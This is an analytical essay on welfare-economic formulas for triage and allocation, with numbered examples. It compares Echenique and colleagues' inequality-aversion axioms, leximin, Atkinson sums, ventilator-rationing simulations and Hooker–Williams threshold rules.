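Weights that change with welfare explain only part of the switch. We can see this by comparing Echenique and colleagues' planner with one who keeps ρ fixed, a comparison they do not make.

Treating the weak first raises the minimum by 0.1 and lowers the average by 0.4α. With a fixed ρ, this is worthwhile if 0.1ρ is greater than 0.4α(1 − ρ), so the tipping share is

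ρ / (4(1 − ρ))

If ρ is fixed at 3/7, that is 18.75%, exactly where the other planner switches when k is 0.5. So a planner whose inequality aversion never changes also stops putting the weak first as their number grows. This happens because protecting more weak patients means saving fewer lives overall, while the benefit, as the function measures it, stays the same. Treating 50 weak patients first saves 20 fewer lives and treating 250 first saves 100 fewer, but the minimum rises by ten percentage points either way.

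The formula for a fixed weight does not include the supply k, and it holds as long as there are enough ventilators for all the weak patients and no more ventilators than strong patients. Within those limits, letting aversion vary adds only a dependence on k. Suppose 17% of 1,000 patients are weak and the supply falls from 500 ventilators to 300. Under both policies, the 200 lost ventilators would have gone to strong patients, so treating the weak first still saves 68 fewer lives than the efficient policy and still raises the minimum by ten points. With a fixed weight, the planner has no reason to change policy. With ρ equal to welfare, the tipping share drops from 18.75% to 16.25%, below the 17% who are weak, so the planner switches to the efficient policy.

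| Ventilators per 100 patients | Tipping share if ρ equals welfare | Tipping share if ρ is fixed at 3/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 18.75% |
| 50 | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 70 | 21.25% | 18.75% |
| 80 | 32.5% | 18.75% |
| 90 | 78.75% | 90% |

The fixed weight gives different shares at the two ends of the table, where one of the limits no longer holds. In the middle, changing aversion has a modest effect. Going from 70 ventilators to 20 lowers the tipping share by about six percentage points.

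Lower survival chances reduce the tipping share more than a smaller supply of ventilators does. If L and H are both halved and k stays at 0.5, the tipping share halves to about 9.4%. Halving the supply instead, from 50 ventilators per 100 patients to 25, lowers it only to 15.6%.

### When the weak outnumber the ventilators

Echenique and colleagues call the cases where α exceeds k the "crisis region". In these cases, the efficient policy is best for any values of L, H and γ. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients are weak and there are 200 ventilators. On average, 440 people survive if all the ventilators go to strong patients, compared with 360 if they all go to weak patients. Even in the second case, 200 weak patients go without a ventilator and have a 10% chance of survival. The lowest chance of survival is therefore the same under both policies, so only the average matters.

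In the crisis region, every planner with a fixed ρ below one chooses the strong patients, even one who puts 99% of the weight on the worst-off. A pure maximin planner is indifferent. The others choose the strong because helping 200 of the 400 weak patients matters only through its effect on the average, so the choice does not require concern for the worst-off to weaken.

This can make the planner's choice very sensitive to a single ventilator. Take 1,000 patients of whom 100 are weak, and let ρ equal welfare. With 100 ventilators, the planner gives one to each weak patient. If one ventilator breaks, the planner can no longer raise the minimum and gives the remaining 99 to strong patients. The choice switches because the minimum chance that the hospital can achieve drops abruptly, even though the function is continuous.

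Leximin breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off patients. If the 1,000 patients are listed from the lowest chance of survival to the highest, the first 200 have a 10% chance under both policies. The 201st has a 20% chance if the weak get the ventilators and a 10% chance if the strong do. Leximin therefore ranks giving the ventilators to the weak above the efficient policy of giving them to the strong, although this saves 80 fewer lives.

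Leximin puts the weakest patients first at every level of supply, so it never produces a switch. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) derives leximin from a strong form of the principle that many people's losses should not add up to outweigh one person's claim. Under leximin, for a given population, a slight gain for one badly off person takes priority over large losses for many well-off people. Few hospital committees would accept that, but a committee that rejects it might still want to give some weight to 200 weak patients whose chances would double.

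A planner can give the weak patients some weight without adopting leximin. Suppose the extra weight goes to the average chance of the worst-off 40% of patients instead of to the minimum. In the example, treating 200 weak patients raises that average from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers the overall average by 0.08, so the planner treats the weak if the extra weight is above about 62%. An increasing fan can take this form, so the axioms of Theorem 1 allow it. The crisis region exists because the ventilator model puts all the extra weight on the minimum, which the axioms do not require.

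Lotteries also complicate the result if the planner measures chances before the draw, as in the earlier coin toss. Suppose there are 100 ventilators for 1,000 patients, 120 of whom are weak. If the hospital draws lots among the weak, each has about an 18.3% chance of survival, so the minimum rises even though the weak outnumber the ventilators. With ρ equal to welfare, the lottery scores 0.361 and the efficient policy 0.358. A hospital could realistically consider such a lottery, since New York's triage officers already select patients at random within a colour group.

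### Sums that never switch

A planner could also add up transformed survival chances. Anthony Atkinson's measure of income inequality uses the transformation u^(1−ε)/(1−ε), where ε is the degree of inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the sum is utilitarian, and as ε grows the worst-off count for more and more. (At ε = 1 the logarithm takes the formula's place.)

A ventilator given to a patient with chance p adds

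p^(1−ε) × (γ^(1−ε) − 1) / (1 − ε)

to this sum. Only the factor p^(1−ε) differs between patients. The gain from treating a strong patient is therefore (H/L)^(1−ε) times the gain from treating a weak one. If ε is below 1, this ratio is above 1 and the planner treats the strong first. If ε is above 1, the weak come first, and at exactly 1 the planner is indifferent.

In the numerical case, H/L is 5. A strong patient's gain counts about 2.2 times as much as a weak patient's when ε is 0.5, and a fifth as much when ε is 2. Neither α nor k affects these ratios, so the planner never switches as ventilators run out or the weak become more numerous. Halving both L and H makes no difference either, because their ratio stays at 5.

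For any ε above 1, this planner makes the same choice as leximin, including in the crisis region. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) proves a similar result for the problem of choosing whom to inform first so that information spreads through a network. Maximising its one-parameter welfare function gives the leximin choice once the parameter is low enough. In the ventilator model, ε only has to exceed 1 because a ventilator multiplies everyone's chance by the same factor.

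Other sums can switch priority from weak to strong patients, but only when survival chances change. With the transformation −e^(−3u), which reproduced the reversal between the two patients, a ventilator adds 0.192 to the sum if a weak patient gets it and 0.173 if a strong patient does. If all chances halve, the gains are 0.120 and 0.249, so the strong patient comes first. The number of ventilators still doesn't affect who comes first, because each person's contribution to the sum is independent of everyone else's, so a sum of this kind can't make priority depend on scarcity itself.

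### Patients who deteriorate while they wait

The model assumes that all the patients are present, the planner assigns the ventilators once, and nobody's condition changes. In a real disaster, patients get worse while they wait, and this can reverse the order of priority even if the criterion stays the same.

Mills (2012), in *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*, studied ambulances at the scene of events such as plane crashes and bombings. Under START, the most widely used American protocol for mass casualties, "immediate" patients, whose condition deteriorates fastest, always go to hospital before "delayed" patients, who can safely wait for some time. Mills sought only to maximize the expected number of survivors, and assumed that each patient's chance of survival falls with time.

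Suppose that an ambulance can take one patient an hour, and that survival depends on the hour of transport as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Hour of transport | Immediate patient | Delayed patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |

With one patient of each kind, taking the immediate patient first saves 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 lives on average, and the reverse order saves 1.1. With two of each kind, taking both immediate patients first still saves only 1.3 lives, because the delayed patients now wait until their own chances have dropped. Taking both delayed patients first saves 2.0, more than any other order. Mills found that in intermediate cases it can be best to start with immediate patients, interrupt to take all the delayed ones, and then return to the remaining immediate patients. *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty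 Incidents* describes simulations in which a policy based on this model outperformed START in every scenario.

This is a serious rival explanation of the medical guidance. A utilitarian planner would also switch from "sickest first" to "most likely to survive" as casualties increased, simply because the queue was longer.

### Withdrawal and mistaken prognoses

Hospitals also reassess patients and can take ventilators back. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) note that most earlier triage models ignored changes in health, used only two classes of patients, or did both. They used records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators in New York to build a model in which each patient's condition changes at random over time. Simple decision rules derived from this model reduced excess deaths from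 a ventilator shortage by up to 25% compared with New York's official guidelines or first come, first served. The rules also excluded fewer patients from ventilators.

The planner in the ventilator model knows which patients are weak and which are strong. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when a triage officer has to rely on organ-failure scores instead (*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, 2023). They applied New York's rules to 674 patients from one hospital system in spring 2020. The simulated crisis began when 95% of the system's usual ventilators were in use and lasted 15 days. About 164 patients lost a ventilator or never got one. Of these, 44.4% would have survived with a ventilator, whereas only 34.8% of the patients who received a reallocated one did. The difference is worryingly large, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

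Withdrawal accounted for 94% of the rationing. The rules performed worst on patients who had been on a ventilator for at least a week and either had a middling score or had stopped improving. These patients made up nearly half of those selected for rationing, yet 61% of them actually survived. Staff following the rules would have taken ventilators from patients with good prospects while believing the policy was efficient. When Walsh and colleagues divided the lowest priority group more finely by score, the share of rationed patients who would have survived fell to 25.3%.

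Even without such errors, the available scores may not separate patients well enough for the choice of policy to matter much. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated triage with one ventilator for every two patients. Survival was 36.3% under a lottery, 38.0% when the organ-failure score determined priority and 39.2% when age did. In the ventilator model with the same supply and 25% weak patients, the efficient policy raises survival from 60% under a lottery to 65%, about three times the gain from using the organ-failure score in the simulation.

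These simulations also treat the loss of a ventilator differently from the model. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume in their main analysis that every patient who goes without one dies. They also check the results with death rates of 90% and 70% for those who had survived in reality. If death is certain, the efficient and fair policies no longer conflict, as with the earlier pair of patients who had no chance without a ventilator.

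### A third type of patient

Lemma 2 can fail when there are more than two types of patient. One example starts from the earlier case of 1,000 patients, 150 of them weak, and 500 ventilators, with ρ equal to welfare so that the weak come first. Ten of the strong patients are then replaced with people who have only a 2% chance of survival, which a ventilator would double.

| Order of priority | Average | Minimum | Welfare |
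|---|---|---|---|
| Strong patients only | 0.685 | 0.02 | 0.411 |
| The ten sickest, then the strong | 0.680 | 0.04 | **0.415** |
| The ten sickest, then the weak, then the strong | 0.620 | 0.04 | 0.393 |

The planner treats the ten sickest patients and then the strongest, skipping the 150 in between. Those 150 are no worse off than before, but they have lost their priority because they are no longer the worst-off.

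## The opposite view: more priority to the worst-off when society is worse off

With an increasing fan, a planner gives the worst-off less protection as society gets poorer, which is when they are in most danger. Many people would expect the planner to give them more. When everyone is comfortable, the person with least goes without luxuries, and a larger total may justify some inequality. In a poor society, that person may go without food or take a child out of school, and a gain to someone better off hardly makes up for that. Echenique and colleagues defend the triage rule by arguing that inequality is tolerable for the sake of survival. Critics can reply that the worst-off may be the ones who don't survive.

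Echenique and colleagues give this view its own axioms and illustrate it with incomes. Suppose a society of two people can have incomes of $50,000 each, or $95,000 and $25,000. The equal option costs a sixth of total income, but it keeps both people well away from poverty, so a planner might choose it. If every income doubles, the options become $100,000 each, or $190,000 and $50,000. The equal option still costs a sixth of the total, but nobody is poor under either option, so the planner might now prefer the larger total.

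### The Grenelle pay rise

Echenique and colleagues also quote Serge-Christophe Kolm's story about the Grenelle agreements, which aimed to raise French wages after the strikes of 1968 (Cahuc 2022, *Inequalities in the French labour market*). In Kolm's account, the agreements raised all pay by 13%, which gave labourers on £80 a month about £10 more and executives on £800 about £100 more. The radical students whose protests had set off the strikes "felt bitter and cheated" because they thought the rise had greatly increased inequality. Executives still earned ten times as much as labourers, but the monthly gap had grown from £720 to about £810.

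The story is a good argument against homotheticity, the assumption that scaling all incomes up or down never changes a ranking. It gives little support for caring less about inequality as incomes rise, because the radicals thought inequality had become worse as everyone got richer. A planner who agreed with them would behave more like the triage planner. Suppose the planner adds up −e^(−u/100), where u is monthly pay in pounds. Giving everyone the same cash rise doesn't change this rule's rankings, as someone who cares about gaps in pounds would want. Its deduction for inequality rises from 66% of average pay before the agreements to 68% after them.

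### The axiom and a rule that satisfies it

The axiom behind the income example is decreasing inequality aversion. If an unequal profile x is better than an equal profile **c**, then λx must be better than λ**c** for every λ above 1. A planner who accepts inequality in a poor society must also accept it, in the same proportions, in a rich one. The triage axiom, increasing inequality aversion, rules out the choices in the income example because a planner who prefers incomes of $190,000 and $50,000 to equal incomes of $100,000 would have to keep that preference when all the incomes are halved.

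The matching formula uses a decreasing fan, in which the set of permitted weights shrinks as welfare rises. As a simple example, let the weight on the lower income be $20,000 divided by welfare, up to a maximum of 1, with the remaining weight on the average. In thousands of dollars, the consistency requirement for incomes of 95 and 25 is

v = 60 − (20/v) × (60 − 25)

The solution is 44.1, so equal incomes of 50 are better. For incomes of 190 and 50, the solution is 106.9, so these unequal incomes are better than equal incomes of 100. The deduction for inequality falls from 26% of the average income to 11%.

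The example is about incomes, but a social welfare function ranks distributions of utility, so a planner could make the same two choices without a fan. Suppose each person needs $20,000 for necessities, and utility is the square root of their remaining income in thousands of dollars. Average utility is 5.48 with equal incomes of $50,000 and 5.45 with the unequal incomes. After all incomes double, it is 8.94 with equal incomes and 9.26 with unequal ones. An ordinary utilitarian would therefore choose equality in the poor society and inequality in the rich one. The example supports a decreasing fan only if the planner wants to give the poor extra priority after allowing for how much more they need the money.

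### Why there can be several solutions

A continuous increasing fan gives each profile exactly one solution. A decreasing fan may give several, because a higher guess at welfare removes weights from the set, which can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The score can therefore rise with the guess and equal it at more than one level. The table applies the $20,000 rule to two pairs of incomes (in thousands of dollars) with the same average.

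| Guessed welfare | Score of (25, 95) | Score of (20, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 25.0 | **20.0** |
| 30 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| 40 | 42.5 | **40.0** |
| 50 | 46.0 | 44.0 |

The first pair has one solution, 44.1, and the second has two. If the planner assumes that society is poor, the lower income gets all the weight and welfare is 20. If the planner assumes that society is better off, the average counts for more and welfare is 40. Each welfare level is consistent with the assumption that produced it.

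Echenique and colleagues define welfare as the lowest solution, though they note that a similar argument could use the highest. Their choice fits the ethical view behind a decreasing fan, because the planner treats society as badly off whenever that description is consistent.

There is always at least one solution, even if the set of weights shrinks abruptly. As with an increasing fan, the score starts at or above the guess and ends up below it. But an abrupt change now makes the score jump up rather than down past the guess, so the score must equal the guess before it can fall below it.

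Theorem 2 states that any decreasing fan, continuous or not, gives every profile a score, and that the resulting ranking satisfies monotonicity, convexity, mixing invariance and decreasing inequality aversion.

### A poverty line and the jump it creates

In this direction, a planner can change abruptly from one rule to another. In one of Echenique and colleagues' examples, the planner applies maximin until everyone has passed a set level of utility, and is utilitarian from then on. If the level is an income of $30,000, welfare is the lowest income when anyone has $30,000 or less, and the average income when everyone has more. This rule also gives the choices in the income example. Welfare is $25,000 for incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, and $120,000 for incomes of $190,000 and $50,000.

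Taking the lowest solution protects each person below the line, however rich the others are. For example, incomes of $1,000 and $199,000 have two solutions, the minimum of $1,000 and the average of $100,000. A planner who took the highest would ignore the person on $1,000, because the average is above the line.

The drawback is a jump in measured welfare. Incomes of $30,000 and $170,000 count as $30,000, but if the poorer person gets one more dollar, they count as just over $100,000. Without that dollar, the planner would rather have both people on $30,001 than leave one on $30,000 and the other on $170,000. In a large country somebody is almost always below the line, so a planner who applied this rule to individuals would almost always use maximin.

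The jump violates strong continuity, one of the axioms of Theorem 1. Incomes of $31,000 and $169,000 are exactly as good as equal incomes of $100,000, and so are $30,100 and $169,900, then $30,010 and $169,990, and so on. But the limit of this sequence, $30,000 and $170,000, is far worse.

Echenique and colleagues therefore replace strong continuity with a weaker axiom. If a profile is better than some equal profile, it must remain better after any small enough change in people's utilities. Every profile must also be exactly as good as some equal profile. The weaker axiom allows a small improvement to produce a large rise in welfare, as happens at the poverty line. It therefore gives the triage planner less protection against measurement error than strong continuity did. If an official overestimates the poorer person's income by a dollar, the planner may conclude that no poverty is left to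 relieve.

Shrinking the set gradually does not always remove the jump. Under the $20,000 rule, incomes of $20,000 and $100,000 are worth $20,000, but incomes of $21,000 and $99,000 are worth about $41,000. The value jumps because the lower of the two solutions disappears, even though the weight on the lower income changes smoothly.

### Zero utility

To characterise these functions, Echenique and colleagues also need an axiom they call Inada, under which a profile where one person has zero utility is as bad as one where everybody does. In Theorem 3, they show that a ranking satisfies monotonicity, Inada, weak continuity, convexity, mixing invariance and decreasing inequality aversion if and only if it comes from a decreasing fan with two properties. The fan permits every possible weight when welfare is zero, and at any welfare level where the set of permitted weights shrinks abruptly, the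 planner uses the larger set.

The proof uses decreasing inequality aversion to compare the weights at two welfare levels by scaling profiles up from the lower level to the higher. This doesn't work when the lower level is zero, because zero times any number is still zero, so the Inada axiom directly determines the weights in that case. Echenique and colleagues think they could probably drop the axiom if they considered only profiles in which everyone has positive utility.

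The Inada axiom has an unacceptable result for triage. If neither of two patients has any chance without a ventilator, whoever does not get one has zero utility, so the planner is indifferent between treating the stronger patient, treating the weaker one and leaving the ventilator unused. The axiom also excludes pure utilitarianism, which Theorem 1 allows. A planner can avoid both problems by using a decreasing fan that permits only some weights at zero, which Theorem 2 covers, or by choosing a scale on which nobody is at zero.

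### Schools, cash transfers and vaccines

Echenique and colleagues give several public policies as examples of decreasing inequality aversion. After the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, Indonesia's economy shrank by more than 13%, and the government feared that many children would leave school for work. It gave scholarships to the poorest students and grants to schools in the poorest districts. Echenique and colleagues cite research that found no statistically significant fall in enrolment.

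In Latin America, governments often expanded cash transfers to poor families during downturns. Brazil's *Bolsa Família* and Mexico's *Progresa* paid families on condition that their children attended school. In the United States, the American Rescue Plan of 2021 barred states from cutting spending per pupil more in high-poverty schools than elsewhere. It also required school districts to spend at least 20% of their relief money on making up lost learning, through programmes aimed at groups such as low-income pupils, disabled pupils and English learners.

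These policies directed help to disadvantaged children in bad times, but none of them shows that the government had become more averse to inequality. In a recession, more families fall into poverty, and a scholarship is more likely to decide whether a child stays in school. A government that always gave the poor the same weight, or that wanted to keep as many children in school as possible, would therefore also spend more on scholarships for poor children. To detect a change in the weights, a researcher would have to compare how much total benefit the government was willing to give up for the poorest children before and during the crisis.

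The American rule on spending cuts is particularly weak evidence because it lets a state cut spending on high-poverty schools at the same rate as on other schools. The 20% requirement is better evidence that the worst-off get priority, but it doesn't show that this priority changes when society is worse off. The record is also mixed, since Echenique and colleagues mention in a footnote that American school budget cuts during the 2008 recession gave the worst-off students lower priority.

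In their remaining example, which is hypothetical, a planner early in a pandemic, when few people are immune, might first vaccinate old people, exposed workers and people with other illnesses, and switch to the most efficient schedule later. But if a vaccine works about equally well for everyone, a dose prevents more deaths among people who are more likely to die of the disease, so a utilitarian planner would also vaccinate them first.

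### What surveys find about income and inequality aversion

Echenique and colleagues cite Costa-Font and Cowell (2025), *Specific egalitarianism?*, as evidence that people's aversion to inequality decreases with income. About 2,000 people in England took part in each of two surveys, in 2016 and 2017. They chose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing where in that society the grandchild would end up. One society had incomes from £20,000 to £100,000, averaging £60,000. The alternative varied, and one version had incomes from £30,000 to £70,000, averaging £50,000.

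From the answers, Costa-Font and Cowell estimated the percentage of income that each person would give up to reduce inequality by 1%. The averages were about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income, so a person would typically give up 8% to 15% of their income to reduce income inequality by 10%. But people disagreed sharply. According to the working paper of the same title (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2024), the most common estimates were above 1.5 or below −1.5, and a negative number means that the person preferred more inequality.

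Respondents' aversion to inequality was only weakly linked to their own income. When the 2016 survey asked directly whether reducing inequality mattered more than raising the total, richer people gave slightly less importance to reducing inequality. An extra £10,000 of household income went with an answer 0.013 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average answer for income inequality was 0.53. In the main analyses of the choices about a grandchild's income, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the 2017 choices about health, richer people were if anything slightly more averse to inequality.

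Even a strong link would show only that rich people object to inequality less than their poorer neighbours do, perhaps because they benefit from it. It would not settle which axiom is right, because both axioms concern how one planner should judge a society that becomes richer or poorer. Costa-Font and Cowell's formula also assumes that a person's aversion to inequality stays the same when all incomes change in proportion, so it cannot reveal whether that aversion depends on how rich the society is. A better test would be to offer the same people the same choices with every income doubled.

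### When each direction is reasonable

A decreasing fan can exactly reverse the triage guidance. If the weight on the minimum is (1 − v)², where v is welfare, the scores for the two ventilator patients are as follows.

| Chances without a ventilator | Treat the stronger patient | Treat the weaker patient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | **0.592** | 0.539 |
| 15% and 25% | 0.218 | **0.261** |

The planner treats the stronger patient in normal times and the weaker one in the disaster. Across a hundred such pairs in the disaster, this saves about 55 people instead of 65. A defender would say that leaving someone with a 15% chance of survival is worse than leaving someone with a 30% chance, so preventing it justifies a greater sacrifice. Few hospitals would accept that, though many of the people who run them might accept the corresponding argument about incomes.

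The difference arises partly because money is divisible. A government can take a dollar from a rich person and give it to a poor one without reducing total income, apart from administrative costs and any effect on work. It can also spread a small budget over many families. A hospital can't split a ventilator, and in the model, giving one to a weak patient instead of a strong one saves fewer lives.

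How much the help achieves probably matters more. A scholarship may be enough to keep a child in school. The ventilator in the model raises a weak patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, so the patient will probably die anyway. If it raised that chance to 90%, treating the weak first would also save the most lives, and the planner would not need to choose between the criteria. Giving priority to the worst-off in a crisis, rather than maximizing total benefit, is most attractive when the available help can get them out of danger.

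The choice of measure can also make one policy look like either kind of aversion, or neither. Suppose two people each need one food ration a day to stay alive. With very little food, a planner may prefer giving one person a full ration and the other nothing to giving each 0.4 of a ration, because one survivor is better than none. If all the quantities are 2.5 times as large, the choice is between 2.5 rations for one person and one ration each, and the planner prefers equal shares because they keep both people alive. The planner has become more averse to inequality in rations as food has become more plentiful, as in triage, but if we measure survivors instead, the planner has saved as many people as possible both times.

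With still more food, the planner's aversion to inequality may fall again. The planner might prefer 1.5 rations each to a split of 3 and 1.2, so that both people have a margin of safety, but prefer a split of 30 and 12 to 15 each, because both people are safe either way. Together, these choices violate both axioms, so no increasing or decreasing fan defined on rations can represent them.

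## Other formulas that mix total benefit with priority to the worst-off

By the early 2000s, economists had proposed several formulas besides the fan for combining the two criteria. They differ mainly in what makes the planner switch from one criterion to the other. The switch may depend on how badly off particular people are or on how large the gap between people is, or there may be no switch.

### Thresholds for each person

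Echenique and colleagues credit John Roemer with the earliest economic treatment of triage. Roemer's *Eclectic distributional ethics* (2004) starts from a stalemate among philosophers. Utilitarians, supporters of maximin, prioritarians and sufficientarians (who want everyone to have enough) can each describe a case in which their view seems compelling. Roemer concludes that none of these views is right everywhere, and that an attractive ethic would agree with different views in different regions of the space of possible outcomes.

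According to Echenique and colleagues, Roemer fixes thresholds for individual welfare in advance, which distinguish, for example, a "tolerable death" from a "worthwhile life". These thresholds define regions where triage may override priority for the worse-off. The definition is not circular because it depends on how each person fares instead of on one number for society.

A simple invented rule shows how individual thresholds can produce the triage pattern. The planner applies maximin if everyone's survival chance is at least 30%, and maximises the average if anyone's is lower. For the two ventilator patients with chances of 30% and 50%, nobody falls below the threshold under either option, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. Once the chances have halved, somebody is below the threshold under either option, so the stronger patient gets it.

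Like a switch based on the average, this rule can count an improvement as a loss. In the profile (0.29, 1.0), raising the first patient's chance to 0.30 cuts the score from 0.645 to 0.30. The planner could avoid this by ranking every profile with nobody below the line above every profile with somebody below it. But then (0.30, 0.30) ranks above (0.29, 1.0), so a gain of one percentage point for one patient outweighs a loss of 70 for the other.

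No continuous function can combine these two principles at this line. On the line, maximin ranks (0.30, 0.5) and (0.30, 1.0) as equally good, but just below it the second is much better. A planner who uses different principles in different regions therefore has to choose the borders carefully or soften the principles near them.

### A limit on the gap between people

The health economists Alan Williams and Richard Cookson suggested in 2000 that a planner should put the worse-off person first until the other person would lose too much. In *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model* (2011), Hooker and a different Williams turned this suggestion into a formula that a computer can maximise. They cite evidence that most people find maximin the most acceptable policy in health care but unreasonable when taken to extremes.

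For two people, the score is

2 × minimum + Δ, if the gap between them is at most Δ

x₁ + x₂, if the gap is larger

The planner chooses Δ, which is measured in the same units as utility. Adding Δ in the first line keeps the score from jumping at the limit. For example, if Δ is 0.2, (0.5, 0.7) scores 1.2 on either line. The score is always the higher of the two expressions.

With Δ at 0.2, treating the stronger of the original two patients gives (0.3, 1.0). The gap is 0.7, so the score is the sum, 1.3. Treating the weaker patient gives (0.6, 0.5). The gap is 0.1, so the score is 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the stronger patient gets the ventilator. After the disaster, treating the stronger patient scores 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 and treating the weaker scores 2 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.70, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator.

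This is the reverse of crisis triage. The planner maximises survivors in normal times and protects the weaker patient in the disaster, switching when the chances have fallen to two thirds of their original values. The switch happens because Δ stays the same while every utility shrinks. Halving all the chances has the same effect on the ranking as doubling Δ, which gives more priority to the worst-off. No fixed Δ produces the triage pattern, because the stronger patient gets the ventilator both times if Δ is below 0.15, the weaker patient gets it both times if Δ is above 0.3, and values in between produce the reverse pattern.

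For two people, the formula satisfies decreasing inequality aversion, the axiom for planners who care more about the worst-off when society is worse off. But it isn't a decreasing fan, because it fails convexity. With Δ at 0.2, suppose one policy gives one patient a 0.3 chance and the other 0.72, while a second policy gives both patients 0.41. Each policy scores 1.02, so the planner would prefer either one to equal chances of 0.40, which score 1.00. But a coin toss between the two policies gives the patients chances of 0.355 and 0.565, which score 0.92, so the planner would prefer equal chances of 0.40 to the coin toss.

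Hooker and Williams mention that Δ could vary with the size of the utilities. That could restore the triage pattern, but only if Δ shrinks faster than the utilities. If Δ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when the chances halve, the weaker patient gets priority before the disaster (1.4 to 1.3) and the stronger patient gets it afterward (0.65 to 0.60). The planner then has to say what determines Δ, and so faces the same choice of context as before.

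Williams and Cookson proposed a second rule with the opposite trigger. As Chen and Hooker describe it in their survey, the planner is utilitarian until inequality becomes too great and then switches to maximin. A continuous version for two people takes the lower of the two expressions instead of the higher. The table compares the two rules.

| Rule | Chances without a ventilator | Treat the stronger | Treat the weaker |
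|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expression, Δ = 0.2 | 30% and 50% | **1.30** | 1.20 |
| Higher expression, Δ = 0.2 | 15% and 25% | 0.65 | **0.70** |
| Lower expression, Δ = 0.3 | 30% and 50% | 0.90 | **1.10** |
| Lower expression, Δ = 0.3 | 15% and 25% | **0.60** | 0.55 |

The second rule does reproduce crisis triage, and without a circular definition. It satisfies every axiom of Theorem 1 except mixing invariance. But the planner changes course because the gap has narrowed from 70 points to 35, close to the limit, and doctors in a disaster give a different reason. The rule also gives no credit for gains to the stronger patient that widen the gap beyond the limit. With Δ at 0.3, the profiles (0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 1.0) both score 0.9, so the planner would be indifferent between a 60% chance of survival for the stronger patient and certain survival.

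### Many patients and one health budget

Hooker and Williams extend the first rule to n people with the formula

W = (n − 1)Δ + sum over all i of max(xᵢ − Δ, minimum)

The formula treats anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest as having the lowest utility, and everyone else as having their own utility minus Δ. The constant at the front makes the formula agree with the two-person version.

Suppose the ventilator model has 1,000 patients, 150 of them weak, with the same survival chances as before (10% for the weak and 50% for the strong, doubled by a ventilator), and Δ is 0.5. Under this rule, treating the weak first scores higher when there are fewer than 550 ventilators, and treating the strong first scores higher when there are more. So here too, the planner protects the weak when ventilators are scarce and maximises survivors when they are plentiful.

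This happens because a strong patient without a ventilator has a 50% chance, which is within Δ of the lowest chance and so counts as if it were the lowest. The fewer ventilators there are, the more patients the planner counts this way, and the more it is worth to raise the minimum. (Below 150 ventilators the hospital is in the crisis region, and the strong come first again.)

Hooker and Williams tried the formula on a budget of £3 million for 33 groups of patients. The planner must treat everyone in a group or nobody. Utility is the average number of quality-adjusted life years a patient can expect, with or without treatment. The costs and benefits come mostly from published estimates, and they warn that the results depend on the population and are not policy recommendations. A hip replacement costs £3,000 and adds 8 quality-adjusted life years to the 5 a patient can expect without it. Long-term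 kidney dialysis costs £111,000 and adds 8.2 to an expected 1.2.

The table shows four of the resulting plans. All of them fund pacemakers for every group that needs one.

| Δ, in quality-adjusted years | Bypass surgery for two or three diseased vessels | Kidney dialysis | Average years per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.3 | all 6 groups | none of 12 groups | 7.54 |
| 5.02 to 5.55 | all 6 groups | 4 groups | 7.36 |
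| 5.60 to 13.1 | none | 11 groups | 7.06 |
| 15.5 and above | 1 group | 10 groups | 7.19 |

As Δ rises, money moves from heart bypasses to dialysis. Dialysis costs more per year gained, but dialysis patients have much worse prospects without treatment. Hooker and Williams think a politically acceptable compromise might put Δ between 5 and 6, where the plans change most.

Most of the bypass operations disappear suddenly when Δ reaches 5.6. Every bypass patient has 6.0 years after surgery, however ill they were before. The worst-off group consists of dialysis patients with less than a year to live, and treatment can raise them only from 0.3 years to 0.4. Once Δ is 5.6, bypass patients are within Δ of that group even after surgery, so operating on them adds nothing to the score.

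A more serious problem is that raising Δ above 3.4 lowers the average, from 7.54 years to as low as 7.03, without helping the worst-off group. In every plan with Δ at 3.4 or more, that group gets its treatment and reaches its maximum of 0.4 years. Hooker and Williams notice that the pure maximin plan has a higher average than the plans with Δ between 5.60 and 15.4. They suggest that one might discard those plans because they do worse on both total benefit and equity.

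### The people just above the minimum

Other dialysis patients do gain from a larger Δ, but the formula doesn't count most of their gains. Dialysis would raise one group from 0.5 years to 1.7. Both figures are within 5.6 years of the minimum, so the score is the same whether these patients get dialysis or the money stays unspent. This is Chen and Hooker's main objection in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model* (2021). They argue that when the worst-off can't gain much, the planner gives them what little is possible and then has no reason to care about anyone else who is disadvantaged.

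The formula can even give a lower score when a badly off patient gains at the expense of a better-off one. With Δ at 0.2, three patients with chances of (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) score 0.9. Moving 20 percentage points from the best-off patient to the second gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.3), which scores 0.7, although the total and the minimum are unchanged. This violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not make an outcome worse as long as the recipient does not end up ahead. Chen and Hooker show in their survey that the formula satisfies the principle for two people but not for three.

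They also show that it satisfies a weaker principle about transfers between whole groups. The donors are everyone at or above one level of utility, the recipients are everyone at or below a lower level, and the members of each group share its loss or gain equally. In the example, giving ten points to each of the two worst-off patients produces (0.2, 0.2, 0.3), which scores 1.0, an improvement.

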